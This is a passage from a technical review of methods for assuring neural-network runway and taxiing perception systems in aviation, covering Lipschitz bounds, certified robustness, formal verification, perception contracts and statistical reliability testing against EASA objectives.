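Here *L* is a Lipschitz bound on the error near the data point. If the measured slope is 0.05, *ε* is 4 metres, *τ* is 20 metres and *L* is 0.1, the true slope is at most 0.08. That reduces *r* from 40 to 25 metres and raises the number of test points along the approach from 72 to 115. However, *L* limits the same error function whose slope the engineers are trying to find, so they have to assume one bound to obtain another. By the paper's formula, sampling a radius of 40 metres to within 4 metres in six parameters also takes a million images around every data point.

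Chou and colleagues instead estimate such constants with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that predicts the largest value of a quantity from the largest values in samples. Users choose the probability that the estimate exceeds the true constant, but that probability holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so an estimate from a finite number is evidence about *K*, not a proof.

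In Dean and colleagues' trials with simple synthetic images and a driving simulator, perception errors grew with distance from the nearest data point, roughly as the bound requires. Controllers that accounted for this growth kept the vehicle near the data, while standard controllers drove it away until the perception failed.

### Smoothness in pixels

Smoothness can also describe how a network responds to changes in pixel values. EASA's MLEAP project distinguishes changes to an image at the level of pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. A network can be stable against one kind and unstable against another.

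A detector's error can vary smoothly with the environment parameters but not with the pixels. In flight, the camera captures only real scenes, and the error may change gradually from one image to the next. An adversarial change produces an image the camera would never capture, so it can move the predicted corners a long way even though no flight would reveal the weakness.

A small movement of the aircraft may change the image a great deal. The distance between two images here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If turning the camera by one pixel, or 0.065°, changes each of the 3,145,728 colour values in a LARD 2.0 image by a typical 0.01, the new image is almost 18 units away. A network whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of distance is very smooth in the pixels, but its output could still change by almost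 18 units after this turn.

### Whether a smooth and accurate network can exist

If two almost identical images required different answers, no network could be both smooth and accurate. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether four image datasets contain such pairs. For each image, they found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single colour value.

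| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three faulty images out of 73,257, and Restricted ImageNet has a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. Otherwise, every distance is more than twice the attack budget, so an attacker who stays within the budget cannot make two images from different classes identical, even by altering both.

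Yang and colleagues use this separation to construct a classifier that is both smooth and accurate. Suppose the classes are at least 2*r* apart. For each class, the classifier calculates the distance from the new image to the nearest possible image of that class and divides it by *r*, then chooses the class with the lowest score. An image of a dog scores 0 for "dog" and at least 2 for every other class. A change smaller than *r* alters each score by less than 1, so "dog" stays below 1, the other classes stay above 1, and the answer remains right.

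Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data. But their ideal classifier requires every possible image of each class, and an engineer has only the training images. A new picture of a dog may lie closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. They leave open how to train a network that behaves like the ideal classifier.

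The separation between classes in CIFAR-10 would allow perfect accuracy on those images under attacks of 8/255, but the leading network on RobustBench reaches only about 74%. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

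The separation argument also fits a runway detector less well than a classifier. It could apply to deciding whether an image contains a runway. But the correct positions of the runway's corners vary continuously, so there is no gap between images with different correct answers.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Engineers can design a network so that its response to pixel changes has a known limit. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer has a Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a change. Multiplying these constants gives a bound for the whole network. This bound is usually far too high for ordinary networks. Ten layers that can each double a change have a combined bound of 1,024, even though a change that one layer doubles may shrink in the next.

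The Lipschitz bound that engineers can prove also depends on how they calculate it. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), one method tightens the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. For the same difference between the network's scores, the tighter bound guarantees stability over a distance 2.6 times as large.

Lipschitz-bounded networks keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1 or below, so the product of these constants is also at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train them. The first adds a training penalty that discourages layers from magnifying changes, though in practice this enforces the limit only approximately. The second uses a formula to convert freely chosen numbers into weights that always respect the limit. The third restricts each training step so that the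 weights never leave the permitted set.

For a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, each image can be given a certificate, which is a distance within which the network's answer cannot change. The certificate equals the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the certificate is 0.28, or about 72/255. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a large score gap of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 to the picture closed it. The bounded network had a certificate of about 0.24.

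A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, it will give the same wrong answer for every image within the certified distance. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified distance of at least a given value.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the approach up to 2 billion parameters. Its network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values from one position to the next, which cannot magnify a change. The table compares this network with BRONet, a leading bounded network from 2025.

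| Network | Images | Certified distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

All of these networks except LipNeXt on ImageNet were also trained on artificially generated images. More data helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds only about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The guarantee also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. LipNeXt's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is 57.0%, well below the 73.1% average of the 30 defended networks in Bunzel's comparison, which have no such guarantee.

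The certified distances are also small. A distance of 36/255 allows 1,296 colour values to change by one brightness step each, out of more than three million in a LARD 2.0 image. The attack budget of 8/255 on RobustBench is not directly comparable, because it allows every colour value to change by that much at once. On CIFAR-10, it allows a total distance about 12 times as large as 36/255.

This method doesn't work on many current vision networks in their usual form because they contain attention layers, which weight each part of an input by its relation to the others. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certificates comparable to those of bounded convolutional networks.

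Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. A common way to calculate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early gives a constant that is too low and a certified distance that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

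Even a sound bound on the pixels does not give the *K* that the grid argument needs. Engineers could multiply the bound by a limit on how fast the image changes in flight to limit how fast the calculated position can change. But an accurate position has to change by about one metre for every metre flown, so this limit cannot be much below 1. On its own, a limit of 1 would allow the calculated position to move backward while the aircraft moves forward, so the error could grow by 2 metres per metre flown. With a *K* of 2, the distance grid needs 2,860 points instead of 72. Proving a value such as 0.05 requires analysing the network, the scene and the correct answer together, which is a task for formal verification.

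### Stability over the whole domain

In Objective LM-12, EASA asks applicants to verify that the trained network is stable over the whole ODD. As evidence, it suggests test cases with input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, in normal conditions, at singular points, and in edge and corner cases. Objective IMP-09 requires the same check after engineers have converted the network to run on the aircraft's computer. For performance, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters, so its request for stability is broader.

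The suggested tests make small changes to the input at a given point in the domain. An applicant could add noise to one image a thousand times and find that the predicted corners barely move, but this would not show how the system behaves on the view from 40 metres farther along the approach. Passing LM-12 this way doesn't establish the *K* that would connect one tested point to the next.

A bounded classifier could offer broader evidence because it calculates a certificate with its answer for any image, including images received in flight. For a detector that outputs corner positions, the bound would directly limit how far a small change in the pixels can move those positions. But noise of one brightness step in every colour value of a LARD 2.0 image amounts to a distance of about 7, far larger than the distances in the table. A detector may well tolerate such noise because it is random,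 but the applicant would have to show this by testing.

EASA considers formal methods promising for a related objective, LM-13, which covers robustness in adverse conditions, but says they appear limited to "local evaluations" in the current state of research.

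## Proof over whole ranges of parameters

Formal verification can cover every point in a range of parameters, including the points between tests. Engineers describe a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unacceptable output. For a runway detector, the inputs might be all the images from one cell, and the acceptable outputs might be all corner positions that place the aircraft within 5 metres of its true position. A proof for that cell would replace a dense grid of tests, without anyone having to estimate how fast the error changes between tests. The method's value depends on whether the verifier can finish and whether the input set contains the images that the camera will deliver.

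### How a set passes through a network

Most verifiers handle networks built from one kind of simple unit. The unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them together with a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose one unit receives two pixel values, *p* and *q*, and calculates

2*p* − 3*q* + 0.5

In a test image, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3, so the output is 0.6. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the output is smallest when *p* is smallest and *q* is largest, which gives 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.1. It is largest when *p* is largest and *q* is smallest, which gives 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. These two sums bound the output for infinitely many pairs of pixel values. The verifier passes the interval from 0.1 to 1.1 to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If the final intervals contain only acceptable outputs, the proof is finished.

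Intervals tend to grow too wide because they don't record how values depend on each other. If the next layer subtracts the outputs of two identical units, the true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Linear bounds avoid this by enclosing each output between two formulas in the original pixel values. Both units then have the same formula, 2*p* − 3*q* + 0.5, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

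Some slack remains wherever a unit's sum can be either negative or positive. For example, if the sum *z* lies between −1 and 1, the output has a kink at zero, and the verifier encloses it between the straight lines 0 and 0.5*z* + 0.5. When the accumulated slack prevents a proof, the verifier can split the input set into smaller parts and attempt a proof on each.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a safe network. The computation needed for completeness can grow very quickly with the number of units in the network.

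### Proofs around single images

The simplest input set is a pixel ball, which contains every image that differs from a test image by at most a fixed amount in each colour value. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, tried a complete verifier on two networks from Boeing. One has about 100,000 units and sorts colour photographs of 255 by 255 pixels into vehicles, people and unfamiliar objects. For 20 correctly classified images, they tested whether the network gives the same answer for every image in the ball, and allowed two hours for each proof.

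| Largest change in any colour value | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs took about 40 to 45 minutes on average and cover very little. If colour values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an eight-bit camera is about 0.004, so the only image such a camera could produce within either of the two smaller balls is the test image itself. At a radius of 0.01, which allows a change of two steps, the verifier proved nothing.

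Boeing's other network predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and another vehicle. It has two hidden layers of 128 units. For this network, the verifier reached a result in every case in less than a second. At the largest radius, it proved 95 of 100 situations stable and found counterexamples for the other five.

### From pixel balls to ranges of lighting

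A pixel ball includes changes that no change in the light would cause. If the whole picture in the example above becomes brighter by *b*, both pixels rise together, and the unit calculates

2(0.5 + *b*) − 3(0.3 + *b*) + 0.5 = 0.6 − *b*

When *b* is between −0.1 and 0.1, the output lies between 0.5 and 0.7, a range one fifth as wide as the earlier one. The earlier limit of 1.1 was correct, but the unit reaches it only when one pixel brightens while the other darkens.

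Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied this idea to a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 units and sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. To model a change in brightness, they put an extra layer in front of the network that adds the same value *b* to every pixel. An ordinary verifier can then treat *b* as an input with a permitted range. To model a change in contrast, the extra layer multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level by a factor *c*. They started from the 1,145 test images that the network classified correctly.

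| Permitted change | Images | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 80 s |
| Brightness ±0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 84 s |
| Contrast ±10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 19 s |
| Contrast ±90% | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 64 s |
| Each pixel ±0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 315 s |
| Each pixel ±0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1,887 s |

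The brightness and pixel rows leave out 48 images whose analysis exceeded a time limit. A proof over half the brightness scale took less time than one over a small pixel ball, because only one number varies. A proof for a wide range also holds for every narrower range inside it, which let Elboher and colleagues deduce about 60% of their results without running the verifier.

Each proof still covers a single photograph, with the aircraft and shadows in fixed positions. The brightness formula also has no upper limit, whereas a real sensor saturates when the sky is too bright, so the proof does not cover overexposed pictures.

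Rotation is harder to describe than brightness because pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle. When a picture 1,024 pixels wide turns by 1° about its centre, a point at the middle of one side moves about nine pixels. A pixel there might change from asphalt to white paint to grass, and the verifier's bounds have to include all of these values. To keep the movement within each step below one pixel, engineers would have to use steps of about 0.11°, or roughly 180 steps for the 20° range of roll in the running example.

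Changing the aircraft's yaw or pitch also just rearranges the picture, except for a new strip at its edge. Moving the aircraft to a new position changes the perspective, so a proof over a range of distances needs a model of the scene.

### Acceptable errors in corner positions

Before a verifier can check a runway detector, someone has to define how far off its corner positions may be. In the design that Bougacha and colleagues assume for LARD 2.0, one network finds a box around the runway, and a second locates the corners within that box. A proof about the corner network therefore assumes that the box is right.

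*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies networks that locate keypoints, which are chosen points on an object, in pictures of an aircraft parked at an airport. It limits the errors of all keypoints together, whereas earlier methods set a separate limit for each one. Suppose a runway's apparent width, which indicates its distance, may be wrong by at most two pixels. Separate limits would have to hold the left and right corners to an error of one pixel each, since they might move in opposite directions. A shift of both corners three pixels to the right would then fail the check, although it leaves the width unchanged.

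Luo and Liu's networks produce one map per keypoint, and the highest value in the map marks the keypoint's position. The verifier encloses all the maps that the input set could produce, then searches the enclosure for maps whose highest points break the joint limits. It certifies the network if it finds none, and otherwise returns "unknown", because the enclosure also includes maps that the input set could not produce. Luo and Liu report high rates of certification, even under strict limits where separate checks fail.

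Their input set is the convex hull of a starting image and several altered versions. This suits brightness changes, since averaging a dark and a bright version gives an intermediate one. It doesn't suit movement, because the view from halfway between two positions is generally outside the hull.

### A camera model in front of the network

A pinhole camera model can supply the intermediate views. It projects every point of a scene through a single point onto the sensor, so it gives the image for any position of the aircraft. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, rebuilt such a model from the same simple units as a neural network, with weights they calculated rather than trained. Their runway consists of two lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. The model switches a pixel on if a projected line crosses any of the pixel's four edges.

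Santa Cruz and Shoukry fed this model's output into a landing controller with two layers of 128 units. The combined network takes numbers describing the aircraft's position as input, so an ordinary verifier can check it over a range of those numbers. The images are black and white, 16 by 16 pixels. The simulated aircraft flies at 25 metres per second and always points along the runway, so only its distance, height and pitch vary. The researchers described these three quantities by where the runway's ends appear in the image, and divided the resulting space into 4,096 boxes.

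They first calculated how far the controller's command could vary within a box without the aircraft reaching a specified unsafe state. This step took up to 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. A verifier then checked whether the command stayed within the limit throughout each box. They give run times for 100 random boxes and for the first 500, with an average of 76 seconds per box, and conclude that the controller is safe. At that rate, checking all 4,096 boxes would take about 3.6 days. The method is sound but not complete, so a failed check would leave a box undecided.

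The safety requirement was modest. The unsafe state was a pitch of about 57° at one height and distance, and the analysis covered 20 steps of a tenth of a second each. Larger images would also take a lot of computation. The camera model uses 68 units per pixel for each line, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need about 143 million units, not counting the controller. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list image size and the absence of noise among the method's limitations.

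A successor deals with some of this. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, allow all six numbers of position and orientation to vary, and use the camera model to train a network with a guaranteed limit on its error. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The camera stays within a stated range of positions and orientations.
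- The target, such as a runway marking or a traffic sign, is flat, has a known shape and is fully visible.
- Positions and orientations that differ by more than a set amount produce different images.
- The real image differs from the modelled one by no more than a set amount.

The last condition limits the noise instead of leaving it out. A separate stage finds the target among other objects, which the earlier model did not include. In a trial with real images of a traffic sign, the estimates agreed with the guaranteed limit. But the method still relies on black-and-white images of a known shape, and most of what varies around a runway has no known shape.

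### A learned camera model for TaxiNet

Skid marks and worn paint are hard to describe geometrically, but a neural network can learn to generate images of them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used such a network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* to study TaxiNet, a research system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. Another network takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

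The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading plus two latent variables, which account for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The version they used for the proof has four hidden layers of 256 units. They joined it to the TaxiNet network and proceeded as follows:

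1. Divide offsets of up to 11 metres and headings of up to 30° to either side into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, have a verifier calculate the smallest and largest steering angles over every offset, heading and latent value in it.
3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to find all the cells it could reach in the next time step.
4. Follow these steps forward to see whether the aircraft could leave the runway.

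Each cell spans about 17 centimetres of offset and half a degree of heading error, and the analysis covers every point inside it. For the images that the generator can produce, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset within its edges, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts with a heading error below 10°, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Most of the undecided cells on the runway are near its edges, where the aircraft points outward and probably has no room to turn. Katz and colleagues do not report a run time.

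An undecided cell may still be safe, because each time the analysis rounds the reachable positions up to whole cells, it adds positions the aircraft cannot reach. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) compares ways of limiting these additions on the taxiing problem. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, a baseline method could not prove the aircraft safe after three seconds, but a method that analysed two time steps together could.

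The generator is the weaker part of the argument. It often drew images with visible defects when the latent variables were near the ends of their range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed that range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible, but it means they chose which images the proof would cover.

They also measured how closely the generator could match each training picture. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Few matches, if any, were exact, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover most of the simulator pictures that the generator learned from. To extend the proof to those pictures, engineers would have to show that the steering angle changes little between each one and the closest picture the generator can produce, for instance with a Lipschitz bound. Pictures from another airport or another season could be much farther from anything the generator can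 produce.

### Perception contracts

Networks for full-size images are often too large for any of these methods. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, instead use a perception contract, which states which position estimates are acceptable for each true position of the aircraft. Engineers prove that the aircraft lands safely as long as every estimate obeys the contract. This proof uses only the controller and the aircraft's equations of motion, so the size of the network doesn't matter. The engineers then test how often the real perception system obeys the contract.

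In their landing system, a deep network finds keypoints on the runway, and geometric software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The simulated approach starts 2,300 metres from touchdown on a 3° slope. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the angle of the sun from about −6° to 34°. Their algorithm searches this range for conditions in which a safe landing can be proved:

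1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, and record the errors of the estimates.
2. Fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if its estimates obey the contract.
4. If some paths leave the safe corridor, split the set of starting positions, discard the lighting conditions with large errors, and begin again.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract under which every path stays in the corridor, together with a map of acceptable lighting. The map is too irregular for a simple list of limits to describe. With the sun at about 14° to 23°, dim light was acceptable because the sun compensated for it, but nearly normal light was unacceptable because glare hid the keypoints. The search had removed real dangers, since eight of ten simulated landings in the discarded conditions left the corridor.

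The guarantee is limited because the method proves only how accurate the estimates have to be. Whether they are that accurate remains a statistical question. Only 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates obeyed the contract, so the condition on which the proof depends failed about once in 13 samples. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions were safe, but one left the set of paths that the proof allows. Li and colleagues note that the statistical result holds only while conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples.

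### Formal methods in certification

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have tried formal methods on a real aviation component, a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The component does not use a camera. The partners used the methods to check the network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project, which ended in a report in April 2023. EASA concludes that the methods can serve several of its objectives, but need further development before they can handle models with very many inputs.

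Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, draws the same boundary in slides from the following month, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The slides propose that approval for the most critical functions should begin with networks that read a few well-defined numbers, "not images". Cofer also asks whether developers could measure the completeness of training data in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space". A camera model makes the same switch for proofs, since it lets the verifier work through positions and headings rather than pixel values.

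### Whether the coverage is complete

For the boxes and cells in these studies, a successful proof establishes uniformity within a cell, which partition testing has to assume because no finite test set can establish it. The proof's coverage is complete for the modelled images in the range.

An aircraft needs a different claim, that the system is safe on every image the camera delivers in that range. This follows from two premises:

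1. The network's output is acceptable for every image in the model's set.
2. Every image that the camera delivers belongs to that set.

The verifier establishes only the first. Any factor that the model leaves out can make the second fail. A patch of snow on the threshold makes it fail for the pinhole model, and lighting absent from the simulator pictures may do the same for the TaxiNet generator. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) observes that no established method exists for modelling the wide range of images a system might meet in the real world.

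Engineers can make the second premise more likely to hold by enlarging the set, but this makes the first harder to prove and eventually false. If the set allowed any pixel array at any position, the second premise would hold automatically. But the same image could then come from two places a kilometre apart, and no single output would be right for both. A useful set has to exclude some images, and engineers have to justify the exclusions with evidence from outside the proof.

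Defenders of formal methods can reply that a stated assumption is better than a hidden one, because the aircraft can check it in flight. A parameter test assumes that the network behaves the same way on untested images, which nothing on board can observe directly. The second premise concerns the image, which the aircraft has, so software could reject any image too far from what the model can produce. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) takes a related approach, adapting a consistency check from satellite navigation to reject faulty position estimates from runway images.

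How well this reply works depends on the assumption. The distance from a picture to the generator's nearest output can be measured, but Katz and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each picture to do so, and a landing aircraft would need the answer at once. A perception contract is harder to check because it limits the difference between the estimated and the true position, and the aircraft doesn't know its true position. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor would have to work backward from each estimate to all the positions that could have produced it.

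## Coverage as evidence about failure rates

Parameter coverage can be useful even if most images remain untested. On this view, engineers use the cells to organise a sample. They draw images from every part of the domain, count the detector's errors and estimate how often it will fail in service, much as a pollster estimates a national vote from a few thousand interviews spread across regions. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on how many items it leaves out, so the huge number of possible images is not an obstacle. But aviation demands extremely low failure rates, and a sample that fills every cell is not a random sample of flights.

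### What a run of passes shows

If a detector fails on a share *p* of images and testers draw *n* images independently, it passes on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Independent passes, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
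|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If a system passes all *n* tests, and *n* is more than a few dozen, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/*n*. A single failure among a million images raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.7 in a million.

One pass on an image drawn at random from a cell is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% in that cell. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passing images per cell, or 59 million for all the cells of the running example. To have 95% confidence that every cell's failure rate is at most 5%, testers need about 328 passing images in each.

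A million passes with one image per cell limit the average failure rate across the domain to 3 in a million, provided every cell counts equally. But aircraft don't visit the cells equally often. If a tenth of all images in service came from one cell, the detector could fail on 95% of them and still have a 5% chance of passing that cell's only test. The million passes would then be compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% in service. A million passes on images drawn as they occur in operation would rule that out, though they would leave many cells empty.

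### From images to flight hours

Aviation safety targets are rates per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, failures with catastrophic consequences should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. We can't compare this directly with a failure rate per image.

The approach in LARD 2.0 runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, which takes an aircraft about 82 seconds at 70 metres per second. A camera that delivers ten images per second takes about 820 images in that time. An error in one image may do no harm if the software compares successive positions, but an error that persists for several seconds could be dangerous, so engineers first have to decide what counts as a failed approach. If a flight lasts two hours and ends with one approach, a target of one failure in a billion flight hours allows two failed approaches in a billion. Showing this by testing would take 1.5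 billion approaches without a failure, which is about 37 years of global traffic at roughly 40 million airline flights a year.

Counting images instead of approaches makes a test look much stronger than it is. Images from one approach share the same runway, light, weather and lens, so a detector that works poorly on worn markings may fail on hundreds of them in a row. A million images come from about 1,220 approaches. If all the images from an approach pass or fail together, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.25%, about 800 times the limit for a million independent images.

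In practice, the images of an approach are partly independent. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for this, in which *m* is the number of images per approach and *ρ* is the correlation between their results:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With a correlation of only 0.1, the million images provide about as much evidence as 12,000 independent ones. Approaches to the same airport are not fully independent either. LARD's synthetic test images show 40 airports. If success depended entirely on the airport, passing at all 40 would still be consistent with failure at up to 7% of airports, however many images came from each.

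### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to the usual targets for large aeroplanes.

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying without a break |
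|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The last two rows correspond to the two highest assurance levels, at which EASA does not plan to accept learned components at first. Flight testing on the scale needed for the remaining functions is expensive but conceivable. However, retraining the network produces a different detector, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

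Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining how much a failure-free record should raise our confidence. If we start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, the chance of surviving another *s* hours after *t* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. Such a test can leave someone confident of a billion hours only if they were already confident before it.

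Defenders of statistical methods reply that engineers do have evidence before the test, such as proofs, careful development or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a component never fails and make no assumption about its failure rate if it does. After a million independent passes, its expected failure rate is at most about 4 in 100 million. To reach one in a billion with the same test, they would need to be 99.7% sure beforehand.

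This works better for a short program that someone has proved correct than for a runway detector, which nobody expects to be perfect. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) mention several Bayesian methods for conventional software but note that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to obtain for neural networks. They intend their own cell-by-cell reliability estimate to supply some of that knowledge.

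### Equal attention or realistic proportions

Testing every cell equally helps to find weak spots but can distort the measured overall failure rate. According to EASA's MLEAP project, developers must trade off representativeness against coverage of rare cases, because they have to amplify rare cases for a network to learn them properly.

Sahu and Carlan deliberately move away from realistic proportions. They look for test images that expose defects and treat a fall in measured performance as a sign that the new images are useful. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but the resulting error rate no longer estimates the rate in service.

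Stratified estimation removes most of the conflict. Engineers divide operation into groups called strata, which can be single cells or much broader ranges, and test each as thoroughly as they like. They then weight the results by how often each stratum occurs:

failure rate in service = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *w* is a stratum's share of operation and *p* is the failure rate within it. In the earlier invented example, one image in a thousand showed a roll of more than 8°, and the detector erred on 5% of those images and 0.1% of the rest. The next table shows the typical error (standard error) of the estimates from 10,000 independent images, by how many of them show a steep roll.

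| Images with a steep roll | Typical error of the estimate for steep rolls (true rate 5%) | Typical error of the overall estimate (true rate 0.105%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in operation | 6.9 percentage points | 0.032 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.033 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

Testing a hundred times as many steep rolls as would occur in operation makes the estimate of their failure rate ten times as precise, with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate. An applicant can therefore test rare cells heavily and still get a realistic overall failure rate, provided the weights are right. If steep rolls made up 1% of operation instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate would be 0.149%, about 40% higher than the calculated rate.

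Airlines' flight recordings could supply these weights for the six parameters of the running example, since they contain the aircraft's position and orientation. This step would require no image labeling. Glare and worn markings are harder to weight because flight recorders don't register them.

### Multiplying use by unreliability

Zhao and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to image classifiers, but they divide the inputs themselves into small boxes instead of dividing the operating parameters into cells. Their method has four steps:

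1. Make the boxes smaller than the distance between examples of different classes, so that each box should have only one right answer.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each box, by smoothing the distribution of collected data.
3. Sample random points within each box and count how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each box's probability of use by its error rate, and add up the results.

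For boxes with no labelled data, the method takes the classifier's most common answer as correct. If a box turns out to contain examples of two classes, the method assumes the classifier always fails there.

| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Average error over boxes, equally weighted | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
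| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

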